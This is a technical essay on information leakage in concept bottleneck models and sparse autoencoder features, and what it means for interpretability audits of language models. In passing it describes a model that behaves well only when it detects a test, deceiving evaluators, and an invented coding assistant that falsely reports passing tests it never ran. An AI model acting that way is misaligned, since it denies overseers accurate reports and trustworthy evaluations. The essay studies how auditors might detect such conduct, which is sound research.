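An auditor who sees a feature labeled "fictional content" has to trust that the label is roughly right. Users of concept bottlenecks and concept vectors made a similar assumption, and it was often wrong. Some researchers give reasons to expect the same of sparse dictionaries. Others describe sparse dictionaries as lacking the causes of the earlier failures, and a third group thinks the answer depends on what people use the features for. Only the third view comes fully formed from a single group of researchers, while the other two draw on papers written mostly for other purposes.

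### The failures apply

Concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders both pick directions in a network's activation space and attach words to them. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write the two methods in one template, which approximates an activation vector $a$ as

$$a \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0.$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction for a concept, and $z_j$ measures how strongly that concept is present. Methods differ in the restrictions they add. ACE, an early method that clusters pieces of images, lets exactly one $z_j$ be active. CRAFT, a later method, requires every entry of every direction to be nonnegative. A sparse autoencoder keeps most of the $z_j$ at zero. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats these three methods as one task under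 different constraints. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi also include bottlenecks. In a bottleneck, the $z_j$ are concept scores between 0 and 1, and human labels usually tie each score to a name.

Because no $z_j$ is negative, everything a dictionary $D$ can rebuild lies in its concept cone,

$$C_D = \Big\{ \sum_j \beta_j d_j \;:\; \beta_j \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

In two dimensions, the directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ produce a cone that is the wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. The point $(3,1)$ is inside the wedge, since it equals $2(1,0) + 1(1,1)$, and $(1,2)$ is outside. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that supervised and unsupervised methods differ "not in kind but in how they select this cone".

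The template fits bottlenecks less well than autoencoders. A bottleneck has an encoder but no decoder, because its classifier receives the scores directly instead of a rebuilt vector. Rocchi and colleagues use its encoder weights in place of an autoencoder's decoder weights. Some of Koh and colleagues' bird models also passed logits to the classifier, which a cone doesn't describe because logits can be negative. But the argument that the failures carry over requires only that both methods select directions and name them.

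#### Two dictionaries for the same activations

The activations usually don't determine which directions to select, because several different choices fit the data equally well. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 if the prompt is a test and −1 if it comes from real use. The second is 1 if the request is harmful and −1 if harmless. Dictionary P has four directions along the axes, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Dictionary Q has four along the diagonals, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

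| Prompt | Activations | Active features in P | Active features in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful test | $(1, 1)$ | "test" 1, "harmful" 1 | "harmful test" 1.41 |
| Harmless test | $(1, -1)$ | "test" 1, "harmless" 1 | "harmless test" 1.41 |
| Harmful real use | $(-1, 1)$ | "real use" 1, "harmful" 1 | "harmful real use" 1.41 |
| Harmless real use | $(-1, -1)$ | "real use" 1, "harmless" 1 | "harmless real use" 1.41 |

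Both dictionaries have four features and rebuild all four prompts exactly. They would score equally under a TopK autoencoder that allows two active features. An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty $\alpha$ would add $2\alpha$ per prompt to the loss for P and about $1.41\alpha$ for Q, so training would favour Q.

Suppose that whether the model refuses depends only on the vertical activation. Only P has a feature for that activation. An auditor who searched Q for evaluation awareness would find two features that each mix it with something else. Inhibiting "harmful test" would suppress the model's recognition of harm. If the model then began to comply with harmful requests, she could wrongly conclude that it behaves well only when it detects a test.

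Settling on one dictionary doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a single dictionary contains all eight directions, a harmful test can be represented without error as either "test" plus "harmful" or just "harmful test". *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a general version of this, in which two encoders for the same dictionary can, for some dictionaries, rebuild the data equally well but activate different features on some inputs. A presence claim can therefore depend on which encoder training happened to produce.

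*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition that prevents this second kind of ambiguity. If every set of $2m$ directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, then no vector has two exact codes with $m$ or fewer active features. In a plane, any three directions are dependent, so the condition fails for $m = 2$. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so much larger sets of directions can be independent.

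#### From shared geometry to shared failures

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the diagnosis to most of the field. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. The paper argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods that read internal states are fragile because many explanations fit the same data, a problem called underspecification. Causal experiments have a different problem, overdetermination. If two pathways in a network can each produce a behaviour, ablating one may leave the behaviour unchanged even though the network was using that pathway.

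The claim that bottleneck failures will recur is an inference from these results, and none of the papers establishes it. The argument is that if the training data don't determine a single dictionary, which properties end up together in one feature depends on accidents of training. Someone then reads a few passages and writes a short description of the feature. For Q's first feature, she might write "test" without noticing that it also records harm. The feature would then carry information beyond its name, as a leaky bottleneck score does.

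#### Bottleneck concepts as anchors

Because so many dictionaries fit equally well, Rocchi and colleagues want outside evidence for choosing among them, but they don't use their result to dismiss sparse autoencoders. They propose bottleneck concepts as "partial anchors". For example, if a few of a dictionary's directions combine to give a bottleneck's direction for "black wings", that is evidence for the dictionary.

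To test this, they trained bottlenecks and six kinds of sparse autoencoder on three image networks, with 168 attributes for bird photographs and 3,545 concepts for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. Their coverage score asks how much of the bottleneck's directions $v_i$ lies inside the autoencoder's cone. For each $v_i$ they find a close approximation $\hat{v}_i$ that uses few dictionary directions, all with nonnegative weights, and compute

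$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat{v}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2}.$$

Coverage can be high even when no single feature matches a concept. For example, two directions tilted 30 degrees to either side of "black wings" combine to reconstruct it perfectly, though neither matches it. An alignment score therefore averages how strongly each feature correlates with its best-matching concept, in direction and in activation. A third measure, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that a linear regression can predict from the feature activations. It can also be high without one-to-one matches, because the regression may combine hundreds of features.

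For one of the networks, a vision transformer, on ImageNet, a trained autoencoder reached an $R^2$ of 0.76 and an alignment of 0.34, against 0.20 and 0.13 for an untrained one with random weights. But coverage was lower for the trained autoencoder, at 1.3% against 91%, because random directions spread out more and produce a wider cone. In a larger dictionary for the same network, raising the share of active features from 0.12% to 10% also raised coverage from 0.7% to 96%, while $R^2$ stayed close to 0.8.

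So trained dictionaries contain a good deal of information about human concepts, but an alignment of 0.34 is far from one feature per concept. Part of that gap is harmless, since most features have no counterpart among the labelled concepts and still count in the average. The anchors also have faults. Rocchi and colleagues warn that human concept lists are biased and incomplete. Their main experiments also use joint bottlenecks, the kind whose scores drifted from their concepts in Koh and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Rocchi and colleagues do report similar conclusions with other kinds of bottleneck.

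### The failures mostly do not apply

Despite the shared geometry, the two methods learn their directions differently. In a joint bottleneck, a "black wings" score that also records something about the beak lowers the species loss if the extra information helps identify the bird. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on a language model's activations, with no species to predict and no labels to match. If the task loss caused the leakage, a method without one shouldn't leak in the same way. Neither group was replying to critics of bottlenecks, so this comparison is a reconstruction from the design of their method and the evidence they offer for it.

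Some of that evidence is hard to explain if features are arbitrary. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, yet many features responded to the same concept in images, and many responded to it in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on photographs of the bridge, so it isn't just a cluster of similar strings.

They also found features that matched the steps of a simple inference. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated features one at a time to see which supported "Sacramento". The five with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected.

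Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. It also shows the risk of reading features without ablating them, since only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity. They also found features for deception, power-seeking and flattery, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality.

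#### Atomic features

The best current argument against arbitrariness is mathematical. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what would follow if a model really did build its representation of each text $x$ as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i,$$

with $M$ "atomic" directions $a_i$, at most $K$ of them active on any text. They make two further assumptions. Any $2K$ of the directions have to be far from linearly dependent, and for every set of $K$ features there have to be texts that combine them at richly varied strengths. They then prove that no dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active features on some text. A sparse description that fits exactly is therefore hard to replace with a rival that is smaller or sparser.

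This theorem does not apply to the toy example, which breaks both assumptions. Every property in the example has a strength of exactly 1, and a plane cannot contain four independent directions. If "test", "real use", "harmful" and "harmless" each had their own dimension and their strengths varied, Q could no longer rebuild the prompts. For example, it could not represent a request that is very harmful but only faintly like a test.

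Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, and they don't fit exactly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg therefore prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the $m$ most common. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

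for some constant $C$, provided that no atom always appears together with another and that the sparsity setting is right. As dictionaries grow, they should pick up more atoms in order of how common these are, and keep the ones they already have.

The theory is therefore testable, and the researchers tested it on two models that turn each text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions.

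One feature in a small dictionary was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. If someone had labelled the small dictionary's feature "transformations", it would have leaked, and on this view the remedy is a larger dictionary.

These results are evidence that dictionaries are not arbitrary, but they fall short of what an auditor needs. A "match" is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so such matches reflect real similarity, though two matched features could still differ in ways that matter. The guarantee also covers only common atoms. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guarantee covers on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ atoms in a dictionary of size $m$, and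 $\sqrt{m}$ is 128 for a dictionary of 16,384. Simulations recovered far more than that. But a plan to deceive an evaluator is presumably rare in the data used to train a dictionary, so it is among the concepts that the guarantee is least likely to cover.

Nelson and colleagues reach a similar position. They prove that ambiguity is possible, but also that two autoencoders will learn nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same features if their reconstruction error is low, the directions that occur together are distinct enough, and the combinations of features in the data are varied enough. On artificial data built to meet most of these conditions, one of their designs was almost perfectly consistent between runs. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, only 38% of the features active in either run of that design were active in both. *How Optimality Structures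 Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that earlier recovery results also depend on specific assumptions about the data.

Sparse dictionaries are trained without a task loss, which is a good reason to doubt that they leak for the same reason as bottlenecks. They could still leak, because the sparsity penalty can also reward leakage. Q beat P without labels or a task, only because one active feature incurred a smaller penalty than two.

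### It depends on the use

By 2025, sparse autoencoders had produced both disappointing benchmark results and striking discoveries. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the task. They argue that dictionaries are good at discovering concepts nobody had specified but poor at acting on concepts specified in advance. They note that the concept was an input to the task in the failures and an output in the successes.

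The negative results that Peng, Movva and colleagues discuss come mainly from two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a dictionary's features did no better than ones that used the language model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an autoencoder did. In the same study, prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than steering with a feature for getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. Peng, Movva and colleagues also count an attempt to make a model forget biosecurity knowledge among the failures.

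The main positive results come from two studies. Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on vector representations of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers each one attracted, and had a language model describe those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a Claude model writes a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this.

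Two reasons make this pattern plausible. First, an autoencoder's reconstruction loses information, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues found no offsetting advantage when labelled examples were scarce, where a compact list of meaningful features could have helped, or when labels were noisy or classes unbalanced. Second, an unreliable feature does less damage in discovery than when it is the detector itself, because a discovery is only a candidate that people can check afterwards. If a feature for "headlines about protests" misses half of such headlines, a researcher can still count protest headlines directly and see whether they attract readers.

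#### Whether the sorting holds

The distinction between discovering features and acting on them describes the main results well, but it separates steps within a project better than it separates projects. Lindsey and colleagues discovered the "rabbit" feature and then acted on it, and the second step made the finding convincing. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic likewise discovered features by how much they had grown, then acted on them by steering.

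The comparisons aren't equally demanding either. The negative results come from comparing autoencoders with strong alternatives. The headline study also compared methods, but Peng, Movva and colleagues cite no alternative for the couplet, so that example shows that a dictionary can discover something, but not that it does so better than another method would. They also acknowledge work by Arad and colleagues, who found that steering works well with the right features. If this holds up, part of the failure comes from how people chose features, not from the use of known concepts.

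The usual alternatives to dictionaries are also unavailable for some tasks where the concept is known. Suppose a classifier guesses people's jobs from their biographies, and every nurse in the labelled data is a woman and every professor a man. No example separates gender from profession, so a classifier trained on those labels can't learn to tell them apart. Someone who finds a gender feature in a dictionary could still try to remove it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that such interventions are not yet reliable enough for debugging. The feature may do something different on biographies of male nurses and female professors, which are the ones the repair is for. That is a reason to doubt the method, but the poor results on ordinary classification tasks don't show whether it would work here.

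For audits, the distinction is most useful for deciding what a feature can support. A wrong label does little harm when people use a feature only to decide where to look, as they did with Mythos Preview's "guilt" feature. But to claim that deception is absent, an auditor has to specify it in advance and use the dictionary to detect it, and the negative results are evidence against relying on dictionaries for that. Checking afterwards can't help her either, because a search that finds nothing produces no candidate to check.

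### Factual questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about things researchers can measure. If bottlenecks leaked because of their task loss, a dictionary feature's activation should carry little information beyond what its description states. If sparsity is enough to merge properties, as in dictionary Q, features should leak too, and the leaked information should concern properties that often occur together in the training data.

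The theory of atomic features also implies that, with the right sparsity, larger dictionaries should agree more with each other and split merged features into separate ones. If very large dictionaries with low reconstruction error still disagree, non-identifiability is the better explanation. Even if dictionaries agreed fully, the features they share might not include the rare concepts that auditors look for, and people's descriptions of those features might be inaccurate.

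In Rocchi and colleagues' experiments, the feature score called coverage did not distinguish a trained dictionary from a meaningless one. If the usual interpretability scores also fail to distinguish them, much of the evidence that features are meaningful is weaker than it looks.

If Peng, Movva and colleagues are right, auditors with a sparse dictionary should more often find hidden behaviours they hadn't thought to look for, but should gain little when confirming or ruling out a behaviour they already suspect. An experiment can test both predictions by giving auditors a model whose hidden behaviour the experimenters know.

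## Leakage: information that a concept's name does not convey

If a concept bottleneck model gives a photograph a score of 0.83 for "black wings", the score should convey only how likely the wings are to be black. Any other information in the score is leakage. Researchers noticed leakage in 2021 and soon found it even in models without joint training, which they had at first blamed. In joint training, the penalty for predicting the wrong species also shapes the concept scores. Sparse dictionaries are not trained on such a penalty, but that alone does not rule out leakage.

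### Models with a single concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays to train bottleneck models with one clinical concept each instead of ten. A single concept, such as bone spurs, gives fairly little information about the overall grade of arthritis, so these models should have predicted the grade poorly. For comparison, the researchers built a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept.

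Depending on the concept, the oracle's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80. The single-concept joint models all had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, and a joint model with all ten concepts reached 0.42. A joint model with one concept was therefore nearly as accurate as one with ten, and much more accurate than an oracle with perfect knowledge of that concept. Its concept scores must have carried other information about the knee, even though the concept losses had a hundred times the weight that Koh and colleagues gave them in the bird models.

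The sequential and independent models did about as well as the oracle, so Margeloiu and colleagues blamed the joint objective. But their results suggest that it may not be the full explanation. The sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, and the same error for the tenth. Its error should have been slightly higher, because predicted concepts contain mistakes that true ones don't.

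Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both the independent and joint models, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They warn that such maps may not suit bottleneck models, so this evidence is weaker. But the bird dataset's labels plausibly explain the result. They are majority votes within each species, so any feature that reveals the species, such as the beak, also helps to predict the wing label.

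### What a soft score reveals

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested separate training on a task where the concepts were useless by design. They took images of handwritten digits and removed every four and every five, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained one network to score two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". With that network fixed, they trained another to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so the predictions should have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 69% of the time.

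The explanation is that a soft score is more than a yes or a no. It depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between the two answers. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, this is exact. The score is $s = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and anyone who has the score can undo the squeezing:

$$\log \frac{s}{1-s} = w \cdot x + b = \lVert w \rVert \, d(x),$$

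where $d(x)$ is the distance of the image $x$ from the boundary, negative on the "no" side. Scores of 0.01 and 0.001 both mean "not a four", but they correspond to values of about −4.6 and −6.9, so the second image is half as far again from the boundary. If even digits tend to lie further away than odd ones, the score predicts parity without any four in the data. Two scores give two such coordinates, and a bird model's 112 scores could give up to 112.

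Mahinpei and colleagues' networks weren't linear, but the scores behaved much like this. An image's position along the single direction in which the images varied most was enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy. That position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is 4" score and −0.67 with the "is 5" score.

The amount of leakage depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial dataset with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concept labels predicted the task label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained model reached 95.9%, although it named the right concept for only 87% of examples. A network that skipped the concepts reached 99.3%. The three concepts explain much less of the task than someone would infer from the drop from 99.3% to 95.9% alone. Squeezing the concept scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%, with the same concepts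 and data.

A further experiment used meaningless concepts, random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values, to predict parity on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. With a hundred of these concepts, soft scores gave 92.4% accuracy. Hard concepts, which are either 0 or 1, gave 78.3%, still well above chance. Each hard concept records which side of a boundary an image falls on, so a hundred of them together narrow down where the image lies. This matters beyond bottlenecks because a classifier can predict well from a long list of concepts even when none of them has any real connection to what it predicts.

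### Why spare capacity and decorrelation did not help

When a bottleneck lacks an important concept, training strongly favors encoding the missing information in the concepts it does have. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two were true. The inputs were seven scrambled functions of the underlying quantities. One joint model had all three concepts, and another had only two.

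They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be certain when they agree and has to guess when they differ. Half of the "yes" examples are then certain and half are guesses, and the same goes for the "no" examples. Two guesses meet in a quarter of comparisons, so the best possible AUC is

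$$\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875.$$

A network trained on the true labels of two concepts got exactly that result, whereas the two-concept bottleneck got 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two concept scores predicted the third concept, which the bottleneck omitted, with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent in the data.

If named scores leak because the model has nowhere else to encode the missing information, the obvious remedy is to add an unnamed score. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this, and the two named scores still predicted the missing concept, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The unnamed score's AUC for that concept averaged 0.4 over repeated runs, with a spread of 0.4, and they concluded that it didn't reliably encode the missing concept. That conclusion may understate what the unnamed score learned. An AUC near 0 is as informative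 as one near 1, because the ranking can be reversed, and with so wide a spread many runs must have been near 0 or 1. The unnamed score probably did learn the missing concept in many runs, sometimes with the ranking reversed. The named scores still leaked, and they leaked nearly as much in a model with all three concepts.

Another remedy, concept whitening, forces the internal dimensions that represent concepts to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to tell whether a digit was below four. The model passed the purity tests designed by the method's inventors, yet each dimension could predict each of the concepts "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3". The tests can miss such information because they reduce each dimension's map of activations to one number, while the classifier receives the whole map. Uncorrelated quantities can also depend on each other. For example, if $u$ is −1,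 0 or 1 with equal probability and $v = u^2$, their correlation is zero, but $u$ determines $v$.

### Hard concepts

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example of how information about a label can pass through concepts that don't distinguish it. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails. If a model scores "fur" slightly above "tail" when it recognises a cat, and does the reverse for a dog, its predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. Correcting "fur" to 1 then destroys this signal and can make the prediction worse.

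They retrained Koh and colleagues' bird models and counted how often a model got all 112 attributes of a photograph right at once.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, one concept at a time | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1% looks worse than it is, because even a model that got each attribute right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 112 right for only about 3% of photographs. But the joint model that put less weight on the concepts had much worse concept scores than the other joint model, and its task accuracy was no better.

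When Havasi and colleagues supplied correct concepts, the sequential and joint models quickly got worse, while the independent and hard models improved. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections help. The results may differ partly because Koh and colleagues kept corrected scores within their usual range, while Havasi and colleagues set them to 0 or 1.

The last model in the table predicts the attributes in sequence, using the earlier ones to help predict each new one, so it can learn that a black wing is unlikely to be red. For tasks where the list of concepts has gaps, Havasi and colleagues added a side-channel, a set of extra, unnamed yes-or-no variables. Users can switch it off, and they can estimate how complete the named concepts are from how much the model relies on the side-channel.

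*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from late November 2026, also uses hard concepts. Its model takes into account which attributes go together, and identifies 72.4% of birds correctly, against 67.5% for a soft model. So hard concepts don't have to reduce accuracy when the list covers nearly everything that matters, as it does for these birds. They are a good remedy for leakage in practice, although Mahinpei and colleagues' random boundaries show that a large enough set of hard concepts can still encode a lot of information that the concepts' names don't convey.

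### Measuring leakage in bits

Mutual information gives a way to say how much leaks. Written $I(A;B)$, it is the average reduction in uncertainty about $A$ from learning $B$, measured in bits, and one bit settles a fair coin toss. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out the two forms that researchers usually distinguish. Task leakage occurs when the score is more informative about the label than the true concept is:

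$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score is more informative about some other concept $j$ than the true concept is:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

The comparison with the true concept is necessary because concepts are often correlated. Birds with black wings tend to have black throats, so a score for one will help to predict the other even without leakage.

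In the parity task, the true concept labels are constant, so any information the scores contain about parity is leakage. Predicting parity from the scores with 69% accuracy, when odd and even are equally common, implies at least 0.11 bits of leakage out of a possible one bit.

These inequalities can miss leakage. Take a "black wings" score that ignores the wings and tracks the beak instead. If the beak happens to be exactly as informative about the species as the wings are, the two sides of the first inequality are equal and the score passes. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a definition that would catch this case. They ask how much the scores $\hat{c}$ reveal about the label $y$ to someone who already knows the true concepts $c$:

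$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

Here $H(y \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. The two terms are estimated by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts together with the scores, then taking the difference between the classifiers' average losses.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their leakage estimates on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all settings, though how smoothly depended on the type of classifier. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage. Early results on jointly trained bottlenecks also looked as expected, but they leave real datasets to later work. A classifier too weak to pick up the leaked signal will make the estimate too low, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove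 that a score is free of leakage.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. People rarely list every concept that a task depends on. If a list of animal attributes lacks "scales", a model that predicts only from the list will do badly on reptiles, even if its concept scores contain no leaked information. Designers must then choose between an inaccurate model and one that gets the missing information another way.

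He therefore defines a benign form. Suppose the representation of each concept splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that follows the concept, and that a user overwrites when correcting it, and a residual part $R_i$. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold. Under sufficiency, the residuals contain everything about the label that the input $X$ contains and the concepts don't:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

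Under localization, the part that follows concept $i$ adds as much about the label, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept adds given the other concepts:

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where the subscript $-i$ means "all except $i$".

To encourage this, he adds a loss for predicting the wrong label after every concept has been set to its true value. The predictor then does best if it reads each concept from the place where corrections arrive, and the encoder does best if it stores the remaining information elsewhere. He proves that minimising this loss gives sufficiency if corrections are already localized and the predictor is flexible enough. The claim that training will also produce localization is a hypothesis, based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. In one experiment that supports it rather well,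 he overwrote 22 neurons of an ordinary bird classifier with attribute values during training, but never trained it to predict any attribute. Afterwards the neurons predicted their attributes with an average AUC of about 0.81.

His main example is a bird model with 22 named attributes and 500 additional unnamed activations. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the 22 attributes. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Corrections helped the leaky model more.

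He also compared which inputs mattered most in each model by listing, for every species, the five with the largest weights in the final layer. Of the 522 inputs, an average of 4.31 of the leaky model's top five were also in the independent model's top five. For two independent models that differed only in their random starting point, the overlap was 4.45. Without the additional loss, the leaky model's overlap fell to 2.01. By the field's usual measures, the leaky model was better than the independent model or about as good.

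#### Whether the defence helps an auditor

The defence works for a birder, who wants the model to identify the right species and respond sensibly when she corrects it, but an auditor wants to know why a model behaves as it does and whether it will keep doing so.

Suppose a model grades knees from X-rays, and one hospital treats the most severe cases and prints a small marker on its images. The model could store whether the marker is present in its unnamed activations and grade those knees as worse. Accuracy would be high on test images from the same hospitals. Correcting the model's value for "bone spurs" would still move the grade in the right direction, and the five largest weights could still belong to clinical concepts. The usual measures would therefore not reveal that the model would grade knees incorrectly if another hospital adopted the same marker.

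Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this kind of problem, known as shortcut learning, is a legitimate concern, but sets it aside because it affects neural networks in general. That is a fair way to divide up research, though it leaves out the auditor's main question.

The overlap in the top five is also weak evidence for her purposes, because many small unnamed contributions can outweigh the named ones without appearing in any top-five list. If every input equals 1, five weights of 1 contribute 5 in total, while 500 weights of 0.05 contribute 25. The unnamed contributions clearly mattered in this model, because the additional 26 percentage points of accuracy had to come from them.

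It is still useful to know where the leaked information is. If it is in 500 activations that everyone knows to be unnamed, an auditor can remove them and see what changes, which she can't do when the information is inside a score called "black wings". A wrong name is also much more misleading than an acknowledged gap in the explanation.

Espinosa Zarlenga connects leakage to sparse autoencoders. He treats localization as a formal version of monosemanticity, the goal that each feature should respond to a single concept, and regards steering with such features as a use of benign leakage. In his view, researchers who study the internals of language models already accept that leakage is unavoidable and try to localize it. An auditor who relies on features needs this localization to have succeeded, at least for the features she cites.

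### Leakage in sparse features

Makonnen and colleagues don't apply their measure to sparse features, but it takes only a substitution to do so. What follows is an extension of their definition and not a result of theirs. The description takes the place of the concept's name. Let $D$ be 1 if a feature's description is true of a transcript and 0 otherwise, let $z$ be the feature's activation, and let $Y$ be 1 if the model shows some behaviour of interest. The feature leaks if

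$$I(Y; z \mid D) > 0,$$

that is, if its activation still helps to predict the behaviour among transcripts for which the description is equally true.

Here is an invented example. An auditor is worried that a coding assistant reports passing tests that it never ran. She has a feature with the description "the user mentions a deadline" and 100 transcripts in which the user does mention one. The feature is strongly active in 50 of them, and the assistant makes a false report in 30 of those, or 60%. It is weakly active in the other 50, and the assistant makes a false report in 10 of those, or 20%. Overall, the rate is 40%. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability $p$ is

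$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p),$$

so on these transcripts the activation adds

$$h(0.4) - \frac{h(0.6) + h(0.2)}{2} \approx 0.971 - \frac{0.971 + 0.722}{2} \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

That is close to the minimum that leaked in the parity task. The full measure is the weighted average of the results for transcripts with and without a deadline, both calculated the same way.

If the auditor wrote that mentions of deadlines lead the assistant to lie, she would be claiming more than she knows, because every one of these users mentioned a deadline. The description leaves out whatever information in the activation separates the 60% from the 20%. For instance, the feature might respond more strongly when the user is angry, and the anger might lead the assistant to lie.

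The 0.12 bits may not be leakage, because deadlines vary in urgency. A feature that activates more strongly for a deadline in ten minutes than for one next month still fits its description. To test this, the auditor could have people rate the urgency of each deadline from 1 to 5 without seeing the activations, and use the rating in place of $D$. If the 0.12 bits vanish, a yes-or-no description was too coarse, but if they remain, the activations carry some other information. Soft bottleneck scores have the same ambiguity, since 0.83 for "black wings" might just mean that the wings are partly hidden.

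How she found the feature also matters. If a feature is unrelated to the behaviour, the chance of a split at least this lopsided in this direction is about 4 in 100,000. The split is therefore strong evidence of a relationship if she picked the feature in advance. But if she searched a million unrelated features for the best predictor, around forty would show such a split by chance, and she would need new transcripts to tell whether hers was one of them.

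A more serious limitation for audits is that the measure requires examples of the behaviour. When a model has never been caught deceiving its evaluators, $Y$ is 0 in every transcript, so the estimate is zero whatever information the feature carries. An auditor can measure leakage for common faults such as false test reports, but she has to assume that the result also holds for the rare behaviours that worry her most.

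#### What is different from a bottleneck

In a bottleneck model, leaked information affects the answer. The predictor uses information about the beak that is hidden in the "black wings" score, so the model doesn't work the way its concepts suggest. A language model doesn't use its dictionary to compute its answers, so a leaky feature leaves the model unaffected but makes the inferences people draw from the feature's description unreliable.

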